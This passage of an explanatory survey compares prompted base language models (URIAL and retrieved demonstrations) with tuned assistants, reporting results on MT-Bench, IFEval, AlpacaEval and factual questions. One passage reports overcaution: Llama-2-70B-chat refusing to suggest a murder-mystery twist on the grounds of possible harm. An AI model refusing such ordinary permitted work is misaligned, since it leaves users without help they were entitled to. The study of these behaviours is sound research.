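# What prompted base models lack compared with tuned assistants: conversation, constraints, mathematics and code

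## Base models, tuned assistants and alignment by prompt

A base model is a large language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a tuned assistant. A tuned assistant usually has "instruct" or "chat" in its name. For example, Meta released Llama-2-70B as a base model and Llama-2-70B-chat as the assistant built on it.

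A user can also get a base model to act like an assistant by putting a few example queries with answers, called demonstrations, before a question. The model then continues the pattern. This is in-context alignment, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that base models prompted this way come close to tuned assistants on an opening question but do clearly worse on a follow-up.

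### What a base model does with a bare question

A base model only continues text. Given only a question, it produces whatever might plausibly come next on a page containing that question, which often isn't an answer. Han (2023) explains in *In-Context Alignment* that web pages may list a question beside related ones without answering it, so a model trained on such pages may produce more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe four patterns in the output of base models: repeating the question, making up extra ones, adding background to it, and answering it incoherently or unhelpfully.

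A base model can know the answer to a question and still fail to respond in the way requested. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare answers from the base model LLaMA-13B and from Vicuna-13B, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations. The prompt was a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and it included an instruction to give only the answer. Vicuna gave the right option. LLaMA wrote a full sentence that contained the right fact but did not follow the format instruction. The follow-up was a request for three ways this affects daily life. LLaMA listed an increase in the money supply as all three items, adding a lower discount rate to the second and third.

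### What post-training changes

Lin and colleagues describe post-training as it stood in 2023, in two stages. The first is instruction fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on text that always consists of a query followed by a good answer. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Developers have since added other methods. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), for instance, cites work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output without using human preferences.

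Han puts the post-training of Llama 2's chat models at about 28,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.9 million human preference judgements. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the best-known answer to how much of that is necessary, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, the paper's word for what post-training does, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with users. Web text includes forum quarrels, lists of questions, encyclopedia entries and patient expert replies, and a base model can continue any of them. On this hypothesis, post-training mostly picks out the patient expert reply.

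Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if post-training is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750 from online communities and existing datasets and about 250 of their own, with no reinforcement learning. They then had people compare its answers with those of commercial assistants on 300 prompts, and took the outcome as strong support for the hypothesis. The prompts were mostly requests for advice, creative writing and open-ended answers, so the test is much better evidence about those tasks than about, say, long calculations. The hypothesis could also be only partly right, since post-training might teach style with few examples and still add abilities when there is enough of it.

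### From retrieved demonstrations to URIAL

If a thousand examples suffice to bring out the assistant, perhaps no change to the weights is necessary at all. Han tried this in August 2023 with the base version of Llama 2. The method needs a store of ready-made exchanges, and Han used 9,716 opening prompts from the Open Assistant collection, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. For every new query, a search model looks up the stored prompts most similar to it. The matching exchanges go in front of the query, the most relevant one last, up to a budget of 3,000 tokens. That left room for about nine demonstrations on average. In symbols, the response is

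$$r \sim \pi_\theta(R(p; D),\, p)$$

where $p$ is the user's prompt, $D$ the store, $R(p; D)$ the demonstrations that the search returns, and $\pi_\theta$ the base model with its pretrained weights $\theta$.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the 13-billion-parameter base model's win rate against text-davinci-003, an older tuned model from OpenAI, rose from 11.4% with a bare query to 78.4% with retrieved demonstrations. Randomly chosen demonstrations raised it to 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came from having demonstrations at all and the rest from their relevance. However, the demonstrations used answers from GPT-3.5, a tuned assistant, so its style entered through the prompt. Han chose these answers partly for their consistent style and partly to weaken the multi-turn patterns in the original data, and left open how to support conversations of several turns.

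Lin and colleagues simplified the method in December 2023. Their prompt, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), uses the same three demonstrations for every query instead of searching for them. They had noticed that plain demonstrations produced answers people didn't like even when the facts were right, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to give polite, structured answers with numbered lists. So they rewrote the demonstration answers in that style and put a set of rules in front. The original prompt is 1,011 tokens long. Because it never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result, which the retrieval method doesn't allow.

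The version that Zhao and colleagues print runs as follows:

1. **Rules.** Under the heading "# Instruction", the prompt announces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Queries will appear under "# Query:" and the assistant's responses belong under "# Answer:". The assistant is good at many tasks, including reasoning, role-play, mathematics and code, and its responses should be well-structured and comprehensive.
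2. **Renewable energy.** The first query asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer opens with a greeting, gives five numbered sources with a short explanation of each, and closes with an offer of further help.
3. **A clip-selling sum.** Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the query asks for the total. The answer works it out in numbered steps: 48 / 2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72.
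4. **Frying a turkey.** The query asks for the proper method. The answer has eight numbered steps and ends with safety warnings.
5. **The user's query.** The real question goes under one more "# Query:" heading, and an empty "# Answer:" heading follows it.

At that point the most natural continuation of the document is a polite, orderly answer to the user's question, and the base model produces one. It would then continue past the end of the answer, perhaps writing a new query itself, so the surrounding software has to cut the text off at an agreed marker.

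URIAL exists in several versions with different demonstrations. The prompt in the original paper has neither the arithmetic demonstration nor the turkey one. In their place are a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money and advice to a detective on interrogating a suspect. AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI), where part of the team worked, now recommends two later versions, one without a refusal and one it labels "safer". *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the safer version, which contains the renewable energy, torture refusal and turkey demonstrations. Its base models therefore had no worked arithmetic in their prompt, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues.

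### The logic of the comparison

Lin and colleagues write the base model as $f(\mathbf{x}; \theta)$ and the assistant as $g(\mathbf{x}; \beta)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input text and $\theta$ and $\beta$ are the weights before and after post-training. In-context alignment keeps $\theta$ and changes $\mathbf{x}$ instead. The prompted base model and the assistant start from the same pretrained weights, so if both show a behaviour, pretraining plus about a thousand tokens of prompt is enough to produce it without post-training. Among other uses, AI2 recommends URIAL for checking which knowledge and skills a base model already has, and which it lacks, before researchers spend money on fine-tuning.

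The inference is weaker when the assistant succeeds and the prompted base model fails, because post-training may have added an ability, or three demonstrations may just be a poor way of eliciting an ability the base model already has. The prompt also shapes the output. If all three demonstrations begin with a greeting, a greeting in the base model's answer isn't evidence about pretraining. Two further conditions help separate these explanations. Testing the base model with no demonstrations shows how much the prompt contributes. Testing it after fine-tuning on a modest set of examples shows how much a little training achieves without the rest of a developer's post-training.

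### Two measuring tools: MT-Bench and IFEval

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. In one item, the model must write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The second task requires the first answer as context. A strong language model, originally GPT-4, judges each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The first-turn score is the average over the opening questions, and the second-turn score is the average over the follow-ups.

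Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. When they padded 23 list-style answers with rephrased copies of the same items, the padding misled GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. GPT-4 did worse at grading mathematics, where with the default instructions it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution reduced this to 3. The researchers also warn that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing scores across studies. The method has lasted despite these weaknesses, and *FairJudge* (2026) names MT-Bench among the benchmarks that established evaluation by language model.

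IFEval scores responses with a program instead of a judge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, a team mostly at Google and separate from the LIMA group) presents 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword, a number of bullet points or an answer entirely in lowercase. Its 541 prompts each contain one or more of these instructions. In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check whether the name or year is right, so IFEval measures little besides obedience to constraints.

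Each model gets four scores. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which the model followed every checkable instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that it followed. A response that meets two out of three constraints thus earns nothing at the prompt level and two thirds at the instruction level. Both scores come in a strict and a loose form. The strict form checks the response as it stands. The loose form also tries versions without asterisks for bold or italic type, without the first line and without the last line, in every combination, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes:

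$$\text{followed}_{\text{loose}} = \operatorname{Any}_t\big[\text{followed}(\text{transform}_t(\text{response}))\big]$$

This keeps openers such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, which matters for URIAL because its demonstrations teach the model to open with a greeting and close with a pleasantry. It also produces some false passes, since a response over its word limit may fit once its first line is removed.

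IFEval is still in use. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of IFEval's four scores. *MM-IFEval-Pro* cites IFEval as the source of program-checked constraints and lists successors with more varied and complex constraints, including IFBench and ComplexBench.

Mathematics and code allow another kind of measure because a program can often check the answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds. At k = 1 it shows how reliable a model is on a single try, and at large k it shows whether the model can produce a correct answer at all.

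### The two central studies of 2024

Zhao and colleagues, at EPFL in Switzerland, asked whether a prompt can make a model follow instructions as well as post-training does. Lin and colleagues had tested three base models on their own collection of requests, only 8% of which came from MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues used all of MT-Bench to compare nine base models with their official tuned assistants, drawn from Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-4. GPT-4-Base is rarely tested, but OpenAI gave them access to it through a research programme. On two of the smaller models, they also compared in-context alignment with instruction fine-tuning, using the same number of examples for each.

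Huang and colleagues, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, asked three questions: which parts of the prompt matter, what happens when other text replaces those parts, and how far the method extends beyond single-turn requests. They used only Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the third question, they used MT-Bench, IFEval, NaturalQuestions (a test of factual knowledge) and T-Eval (a test of tool use).

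| Condition | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 2 in three sizes |
| Base model with prompt | URIAL on all nine models; up to 50 demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 on Llama-3.1-8B | Standard URIAL, and the best-scoring variant for each size |
| Base model after the researchers' own fine-tuning | 3 to 4,000 examples from SkillMix, a synthetic dataset | LIMA's 1,000 examples, or about 56,000 from Alpaca, written by GPT-4 |
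| Tuned assistant | The official version of each of the nine | Llama 2 chat, with and without its standing instructions |

Some technical choices affect how to read the results. Zhao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. For base models they added a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens already in the text less likely to recur, to keep the output from looping. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so their fine-tuned models represent a light form of instruction fine-tuning. All the models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the results describe that generation.

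## Answering a single request

On single requests, some prompted base models from 2023 scored slightly higher than the official assistants built on the same weights. With newer models, the assistants are usually ahead, but the size of the gap varies considerably between tests.

### Results on URIAL's own test set

Lin and colleagues put together 1,000 prompts to test URIAL. Of these, 800 are ordinary requests, mostly from AlpacaEval (a collection of instructions for assistants) and LIMA, and 200 are attempts to draw out harmful content. GPT-4 graded each answer to an ordinary request from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded the remaining answers for safety. The averages over the six aspects were:

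| Model | Base, no demonstrations | Base with URIAL | Tuned assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Much of the gain came from the style of the demonstrations. Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 with three plainly written demonstrations, 3.72 with three demonstrations retrieved for each query, and 4.33 with URIAL's rules and restyled answers. Engagement is one of the six aspects, so the judge was partly grading the style that the prompt supplies. Human raters still agreed with the overall result. On 100 of the prompts, they preferred Llama-2-70B with URIAL in 16.5% of comparisons and Llama-2-70B-chat in 8.4%, and called the other 75.1% ties.

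AI2 Mosaic's *URIAL*, the project's code repository, has a larger head-to-head comparison of the same two models. On helpfulness, its percentages correspond to the prompted base model winning on 284 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts (35%), tying on 340 (42%) and losing on 181 (22%). The base model also won more often than it lost on depth, 48% to 36%, although its answers were shorter, averaging 1,087 characters to the chat model's 1,524. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so length probably didn't produce these wins.

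Some of the prompted base model's wins may have come from the chat model's caution. Lin and colleagues describe a user who wanted a good twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70B-chat refused because, it said, murder mysteries could cause harm or discomfort, while the prompted base model offered ten ideas. The team had run the chat model with its recommended system prompt, which they acknowledge can push an assistant towards safety. Huang and colleagues later tested the Llama 2 chat models with and without that system prompt, on 200 prompts from the same test set. At 70 billion parameters, the base model beat the chat model in both conditions with every version of the full URIAL prompt, so that result doesn't depend on the system prompt. At 7 and 13 billion, the chat model beat every version.

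The gap between a prompted base model and a tuned assistant may depend on the test set. On this one, GPT-4 averaged 4.80, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.75, and Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, which are practically the same. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ much more clearly on MT-Bench's opening questions, where AI2 Mosaic lists scores of 8.96 and 8.07. Because the first test set barely separates those two models, its scores can't measure that gap precisely.

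### First-turn scores on MT-Bench

MT-Bench spreads models out more, partly because it gives equal weight to mathematics, coding and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report these first-turn scores for their nine pairs:

| Model | Base with URIAL | Tuned assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | −1.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | −1.45 |
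| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | −1.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | +0.18 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | −1.07 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | −1.00 |

Only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 score as well as their assistants. They lead by 0.24 and 0.18 points, but the test has 80 questions, so these results are better read as ties. Across all nine pairs, the assistant leads by an average of 0.84 points, a modest gap compared with the one on follow-up questions.

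The gap widened from one model generation to the next mainly because the assistants improved. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the prompted base model gained 0.10 points and the assistant gained 1.59. From Mistral-7B-v0.1 to v0.2, the prompted base model lost 0.50 and the assistant gained 0.75. Developers may have become better at post-training. The prompt may also suit older models better, since Lin and colleagues developed URIAL on Llama 2 and the first Mistral. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best demonstrations differ from one base model to another.

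There is some evidence that both explanations are right. Zhao and colleagues searched a set of high-quality examples for demonstrations to add to URIAL, keeping those that raised the MT-Bench score most. Their best prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, it reached 7.52, closing about half. The assistants still scored higher, and these figures are optimistic estimates of what a better prompt can do because the researchers chose the demonstrations using MT-Bench itself.

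Huang and colleagues also ran MT-Bench on Llama 2, and their scores are lower throughout:

| Model | Bare base | Base with URIAL | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.75 | 4.39 | 6.54 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.96 | 4.71 | 6.71 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.05 | 6.34 | 6.65 |

Here Llama-2-70B with URIAL is 0.31 points behind the chat model, whereas Zhao and colleagues report it 0.24 points ahead. The same team had found it ahead on URIAL's own test set. So the claim that a prompt can match post-training on a single request holds at best for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and for Llama-2-70B the result depends on the test and the details of the set-up.

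### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the effect of decoding

A base model does surprisingly well on MT-Bench without demonstrations if its decoding settings are chosen carefully. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 this way, using their usual temperature of zero and repetition penalty. It scored 6.61 on the first turn in one experiment and 6.52 in another, against about 7.0 with URIAL. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 without demonstrations and 6.95 with them.

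The effect makes sense because sampling at a high temperature sometimes picks an unlikely token, and a base model then tends to continue from the mistake. Always taking the top token avoids this, with the repetition penalty added to prevent loops. The tuned Mistral scored about the same under every setting, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the model's probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives good text. Decoding may also explain part of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues, who also always took the top token but mention no repetition penalty. Their bare base models scored between 2.75 and 4.05. This comparison is loose because the two teams tested different bare models.

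A score of 6.5 makes the bare base model look closer to a usable assistant than it is. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives each model 805 single requests, and a language model judges whether its answer or GPT-4-Turbo's is better. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. With the same careful decoding, Zhao and colleagues obtained these win rates:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
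|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| URIAL | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| One random SkillMix example | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| Three random SkillMix examples | 12.5% | 11.6% |

On MT-Bench, adding demonstrations to careful decoding seems to raise the score by only about half a point, but against a strong opponent it multiplies the number of wins by three or four. A judge that grades an answer alone can give a generous score to one that is merely adequate, but the same answer rarely wins when compared with a better one.

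SkillMix examples beat URIAL's on AlpacaEval, possibly because they teach the base model to imitate its opponent's style. GPT-4-Turbo is the opponent and also wrote the SkillMix answers. Model size matters as well. Mixtral-8x22B had a 14.8% win rate with URIAL's three demonstrations alone. Zhao and colleagues give no win rates for the tuned assistants, so their AlpacaEval results show how much a prompt helps but not how far the prompted models remain behind.

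### Removing parts of the prompt

Since demonstrations do more than careful decoding can, the next step is to find out what in the prompt is responsible. Huang and colleagues divided URIAL into its format, its rules and its demonstrations. The format is the Markdown symbols that set queries and answers apart. When they removed it but kept the rules or the demonstrations, plain labels such as "Query:" stayed in place. They tried all eight combinations on Llama 2, using 100 ordinary and 100 safety prompts from URIAL's test set, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average scores out of 5 were:

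| Parts of the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, rules and demonstrations | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| Rules and demonstrations | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Format and demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Demonstrations only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and rules | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Rules only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Bare query | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

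The demonstrations matter far more than the rules or the format. The 7B model's lowest score with them, 4.19, is higher than the 70B model's best score without them, 3.81. When the prompt includes demonstrations, the rules and the format change the average by at most 0.15. Without demonstrations, both help, and the format alone raises each model's score by at least 0.7 points over a bare query.

The 70B model's odd result of 1.74 with rules only came from empty answers. In 161 of the 200 cases, it wrote "Query:" again instead of answering, as if starting the next entry in the list of conversations that the rules describe, and the software cuts the text off at that marker. The smaller models mostly avoided this. The error was in turn-taking and had little to do with the 70B model's knowledge.

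Zhao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about rules when they tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations, with and without the rules, on Mistral-7B-v0.2. The rules made no clear difference to MT-Bench scores, while each added demonstration tended to raise the first-turn score and lower the second-turn score. A base model seems to benefit much more from a few good answers than from a description of one.

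The rules do affect safety. With demonstrations present but no Markdown, adding the rules to the 7B prompt raised the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. For the 13B model, safety rose from 4.70 to 4.92 and helpfulness fell from 4.50 to 4.46. These losses in helpfulness are small for a sample of 100 prompts, but they also appeared at both sizes when the Markdown was present. The 70B model showed no such trade-off, because its safety score was already at least 4.97 without the rules and its helpfulness rose slightly with them.

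A single sentence in a demonstration can have a similar effect. URIAL's answer to the torture question includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." Huang and colleagues replaced the three demonstration answers with ones written by GPT-4, whose reply to that question discouraged revenge without refusing outright. The safety score fell to 3.50 for the 7B model and 3.84 for the 13B model. Adding the refusal sentence to GPT-4's answer raised the scores to 3.88 and 4.36, and the number of 7B answers with the lowest possible score dropped from 32 to 23 out of 100. The 70B model scored 4.92 without the sentence and 4.93 with it. Small base models copy the wording of a refusal fairly literally, while the 70B model apparently picks up the intended behaviour from a milder example.

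### Matching questions with answers

A demonstration consists of a question and an answer, and Zhao and colleagues tested which of the two matters and whether they need to belong together. They were following up research on classification and multiple-choice tasks in which demonstrations with random labels had worked nearly as well as correct ones. They used URIAL's three demonstrations, and then six, adding the three that their search had found for each model. The first-turn MT-Bench scores were:

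| What the prompt shows | Mistral, 3 | Llama, 3 | Mistral, 6 | Llama, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
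| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Three demonstrations help almost as much when they contain only the answers. Removing the questions lowers the score by 0.05 points for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B. A few good answers are apparently enough to indicate what sort of text should follow, and the model doesn't need to be shown that an answer responds to a question.

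Demonstrations can also lead a base model away from answering the question. If every answer in the prompt belongs to a different question, the most natural continuation is another mismatched answer. Scores fall below those of a model with no demonstrations, and in most cases they fall further with six mismatched pairs, which make the pattern more obvious. The lowest score is 1.50, close to the minimum of 1. With three demonstrations, random answers from the same category lower scores less, since a coding question is still followed by something that looks like a coding answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore stress correct style even more than correct content.

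Including questions without answers in the prompt also lowers the score, because the model sometimes tries to answer all of them along with the real one. The researchers saw this when they ran the same experiment on the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, whose first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 4.29. Even the correct URIAL prompt lowered this assistant's score, to 7.58. The demonstrations help a base model by showing it what kind of document it is continuing, which a tuned assistant has already learned from training.

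With six demonstrations, correct question-answer pairs score higher than answers alone, by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Part of this gap may be due to how Zhao and colleagues selected the three extra examples, which they chose as complete pairs that raised the MT-Bench score. Still, the gap suggests that a base model can also learn something from the relation between a question and its answer when the examples are good.

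### Whether the substance matches too

These experiments show that a prompt can supply an assistant's style. A base model might still have less to say than its assistant, or say different things. Lin and colleagues examined this token by token. They had the assistant answer a query, and at every position gave the base model the query and the assistant's answer up to that point. They then looked up the base rank $\eta$, the place of the assistant's next token in the base model's list of candidates:

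- **Unshifted** ($\eta = 1$): the base model's first choice is the same token.
- **Marginal** ($1 < \eta \leq 3$): the token is the base model's second or third choice.
- **Shifted** ($\eta > 3$): the base model would be unlikely to pick it.

Averaged over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its chat model, and another 14.5% were marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. In one answer about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all unshifted. The two models differed more at the start of an answer than later.

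Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the effect of the prompt itself. On 25 examples, URIAL noticeably changed Mistral-7B-v0.2's predictions only for the first few tokens of an answer. After that, they were almost the same as without the prompt. In the models the researchers fine-tuned, the predictions differed from the base model's throughout the answer.

Agreement of this kind shows that a base model can usually continue an assistant's answer, but not that it would have arrived at that answer itself. At every step the base model is given the assistant's preceding text, so its own earlier choices never affect its later ones. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would be shifted, and a single "However" can determine what the next sentence says.

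Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, let base models write whole answers and measured how close they came. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of open-ended English questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short questions on disputed matters, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. LIMA-OE has 50 questions from LIMA that allow many good answers. The similarity of two answers is the share of distinct word stems that they have in common:

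$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of stems in the two answers, without very common words. For each question, the base model wrote five answers, and the researchers kept the highest similarity to an answer from the assistant. Two answers from the same assistant aren't identical either, so the target was the assistant's average similarity to itself. The results for Llama 2 were:

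| Prompt for the base model | ConflictingQA | LIMA-OE |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the chat model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Three similar questions, answered by the chat model | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the chat model, with summaries | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Target: the chat model compared with itself | 0.36 | 0.34 |

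With summaries in the prompt, the base model reached the target on LIMA-OE and came near it on ConflictingQA. Mistral did slightly better, scoring 0.35 on both sets against targets of 0.35 and 0.29. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out the useful part of what a base model can already produce but doesn't extend what it can produce, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis.

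The summaries make this result less impressive. GPT-4 wrote each one from the assistant's answer and was told to include everything important for writing a similar answer. The base model therefore received an outline of the content and only had to write it out. The comparison also favors the base model, because its figure is the best of five attempts, while the target is an average. The five answers with summaries had an average similarity of 0.28 on LIMA-OE and 0.25 on ConflictingQA.

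The rows without summaries are better evidence about substance. On LIMA-OE, the base model rose from 0.17 to 0.28 with no information about the assistant's answer to the question, and the summary added only 0.05. Summaries also didn't clearly improve the answers. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of answers written with summaries at 4.60 on LIMA-OE, compared with 4.74 for the prompt with three similar questions and 4.94 for the chat model. On factuality, all these prompts except the one without demonstrations scored within 0.1 points of the chat model or above it. ConflictingQA was harder for the base model. With URIAL, it wrote about 200 words per answer and scored 3.18 for depth, while the chat model wrote about 410 words and scored 4.48.

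Lake and colleagues explain this difference in depth by examining the combined content of several answers. A bare base model usually answers a disputed question by arguing for yes or for no, and another attempt may argue the opposite. The chat model tends to present both sides in one answer. GPT-4 usually rated a base model's answer as unhelpful when it included something the chat model had left out. On questions like these, post-training seems to combine material that the base model would spread across several attempts. The researchers tested only small models and excluded coding, rewriting and summarising, so their conclusion doesn't extend to tasks with one right answer.

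### Factual questions

If a base model already has the knowledge, it should do well on plain factual questions, and on one test it does better than its assistant. Huang and colleagues ran Llama 2 on the 3,610 test questions of NaturalQuestions, with these percentages correct:

| Condition | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare base model | 30.7 | 36.3 | 42.2 |
| Standard URIAL | 27.5 | 30.2 | 34.3 |
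| Best variant from the earlier tests | 17.8 | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 18.2 | 22.7 | 34.0 |
| Chat model | 18.6 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Chat model with standing instructions | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.0 |

The base model without an alignment prompt does best at every size. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment, by fine-tuning or by prompt, can reduce the knowledge available to a model. They add that prompting preserves more of it than fine-tuning.

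The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation for much of the difference. An answer counts as correct if its first sentence contains the right name or date, regardless of what follows. A bare base model often answers right away, and it loses nothing under this rule if it then repeats itself or drifts into nonsense. URIAL's demonstrations teach the model to open with a greeting, which can take up the first sentence before any fact appears. Chat models have similar habits, so both can give the right answer in a later sentence and still be marked wrong.

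The table supports this reading. Standing instructions lower the 70B chat model's score from 29.4% to 18.0%, though they can't remove knowledge from its weights. At 7B, the "best variant" is URIAL without its Markdown symbols, and it scores almost ten points lower than the standard version. The bare and prompted base models also share weights, so the eight-point difference between them at 70B must come from how the model answers. The prompt might sometimes lead the model to a wrong fact, but this scoring can't distinguish that from a right fact in the second sentence.

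Judges who read the whole answer see much less difference. When AI2 Mosaic compared base Llama-2-70B, prompted with URIAL, against the chat model, the two tied on factuality in 81% of cases and each won 9.4%. Training can still damage some knowledge. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta Platforms, while Mistral-7B-Instruct replied that the name was unchanged. Lin and colleagues suggest that the assistant had overfitted to its fine-tuning data and forgotten the fact, though a single example can't show how common this is.

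## The second turn of a conversation

Prompted base models fall much further behind when the user asks a follow-up. In the nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues compared on MT-Bench, the assistant leads by an average of 0.84 points on the opening question and 2.04 on the follow-up. Part of the extra gap seems to come from the standard prompt, which contains only single exchanges. Tuned assistants also get worse as a conversation goes on, and many still did in 2026.

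### The prompt at the second turn

In the MT-Bench item about Hawaii, the follow-up is to rewrite the blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. At this point, the prompt for a base model with URIAL contains, in order, the rules, the three demonstrations, the request for a blog post, the model's own post, the request for a rewrite, and an empty "# Answer:" heading. The model therefore has everything it needs to rewrite the post.

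The layout is misleading, though. The rules describe the document as a list of conversations, but nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. By the follow-up, the document has four complete query-answer pairs, none of which depends on the one before it, so a natural continuation is another self-contained answer in the same style. In this item, even the usual opening "Hello!" would break the rule about the letter A.

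The model's first answer is also part of the input to the second turn. If the blog post is poor, the rewrite starts from poor material, so part of the second-turn gap may carry over from the first turn.

### Second-turn scores on MT-Bench

Zhao and colleagues report these second-turn scores. The last two columns give the change from each model's own first-turn score.

| Model | Base with URIAL | Tuned assistant | Difference | Change, base | Change, assistant |
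|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.91 | 5.91 | −2.00 | −1.84 | −1.23 |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.61 | 7.03 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.65 | 7.42 | −2.77 | −2.19 | −0.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.09 | 8.51 | −3.42 | −2.62 | −0.45 |
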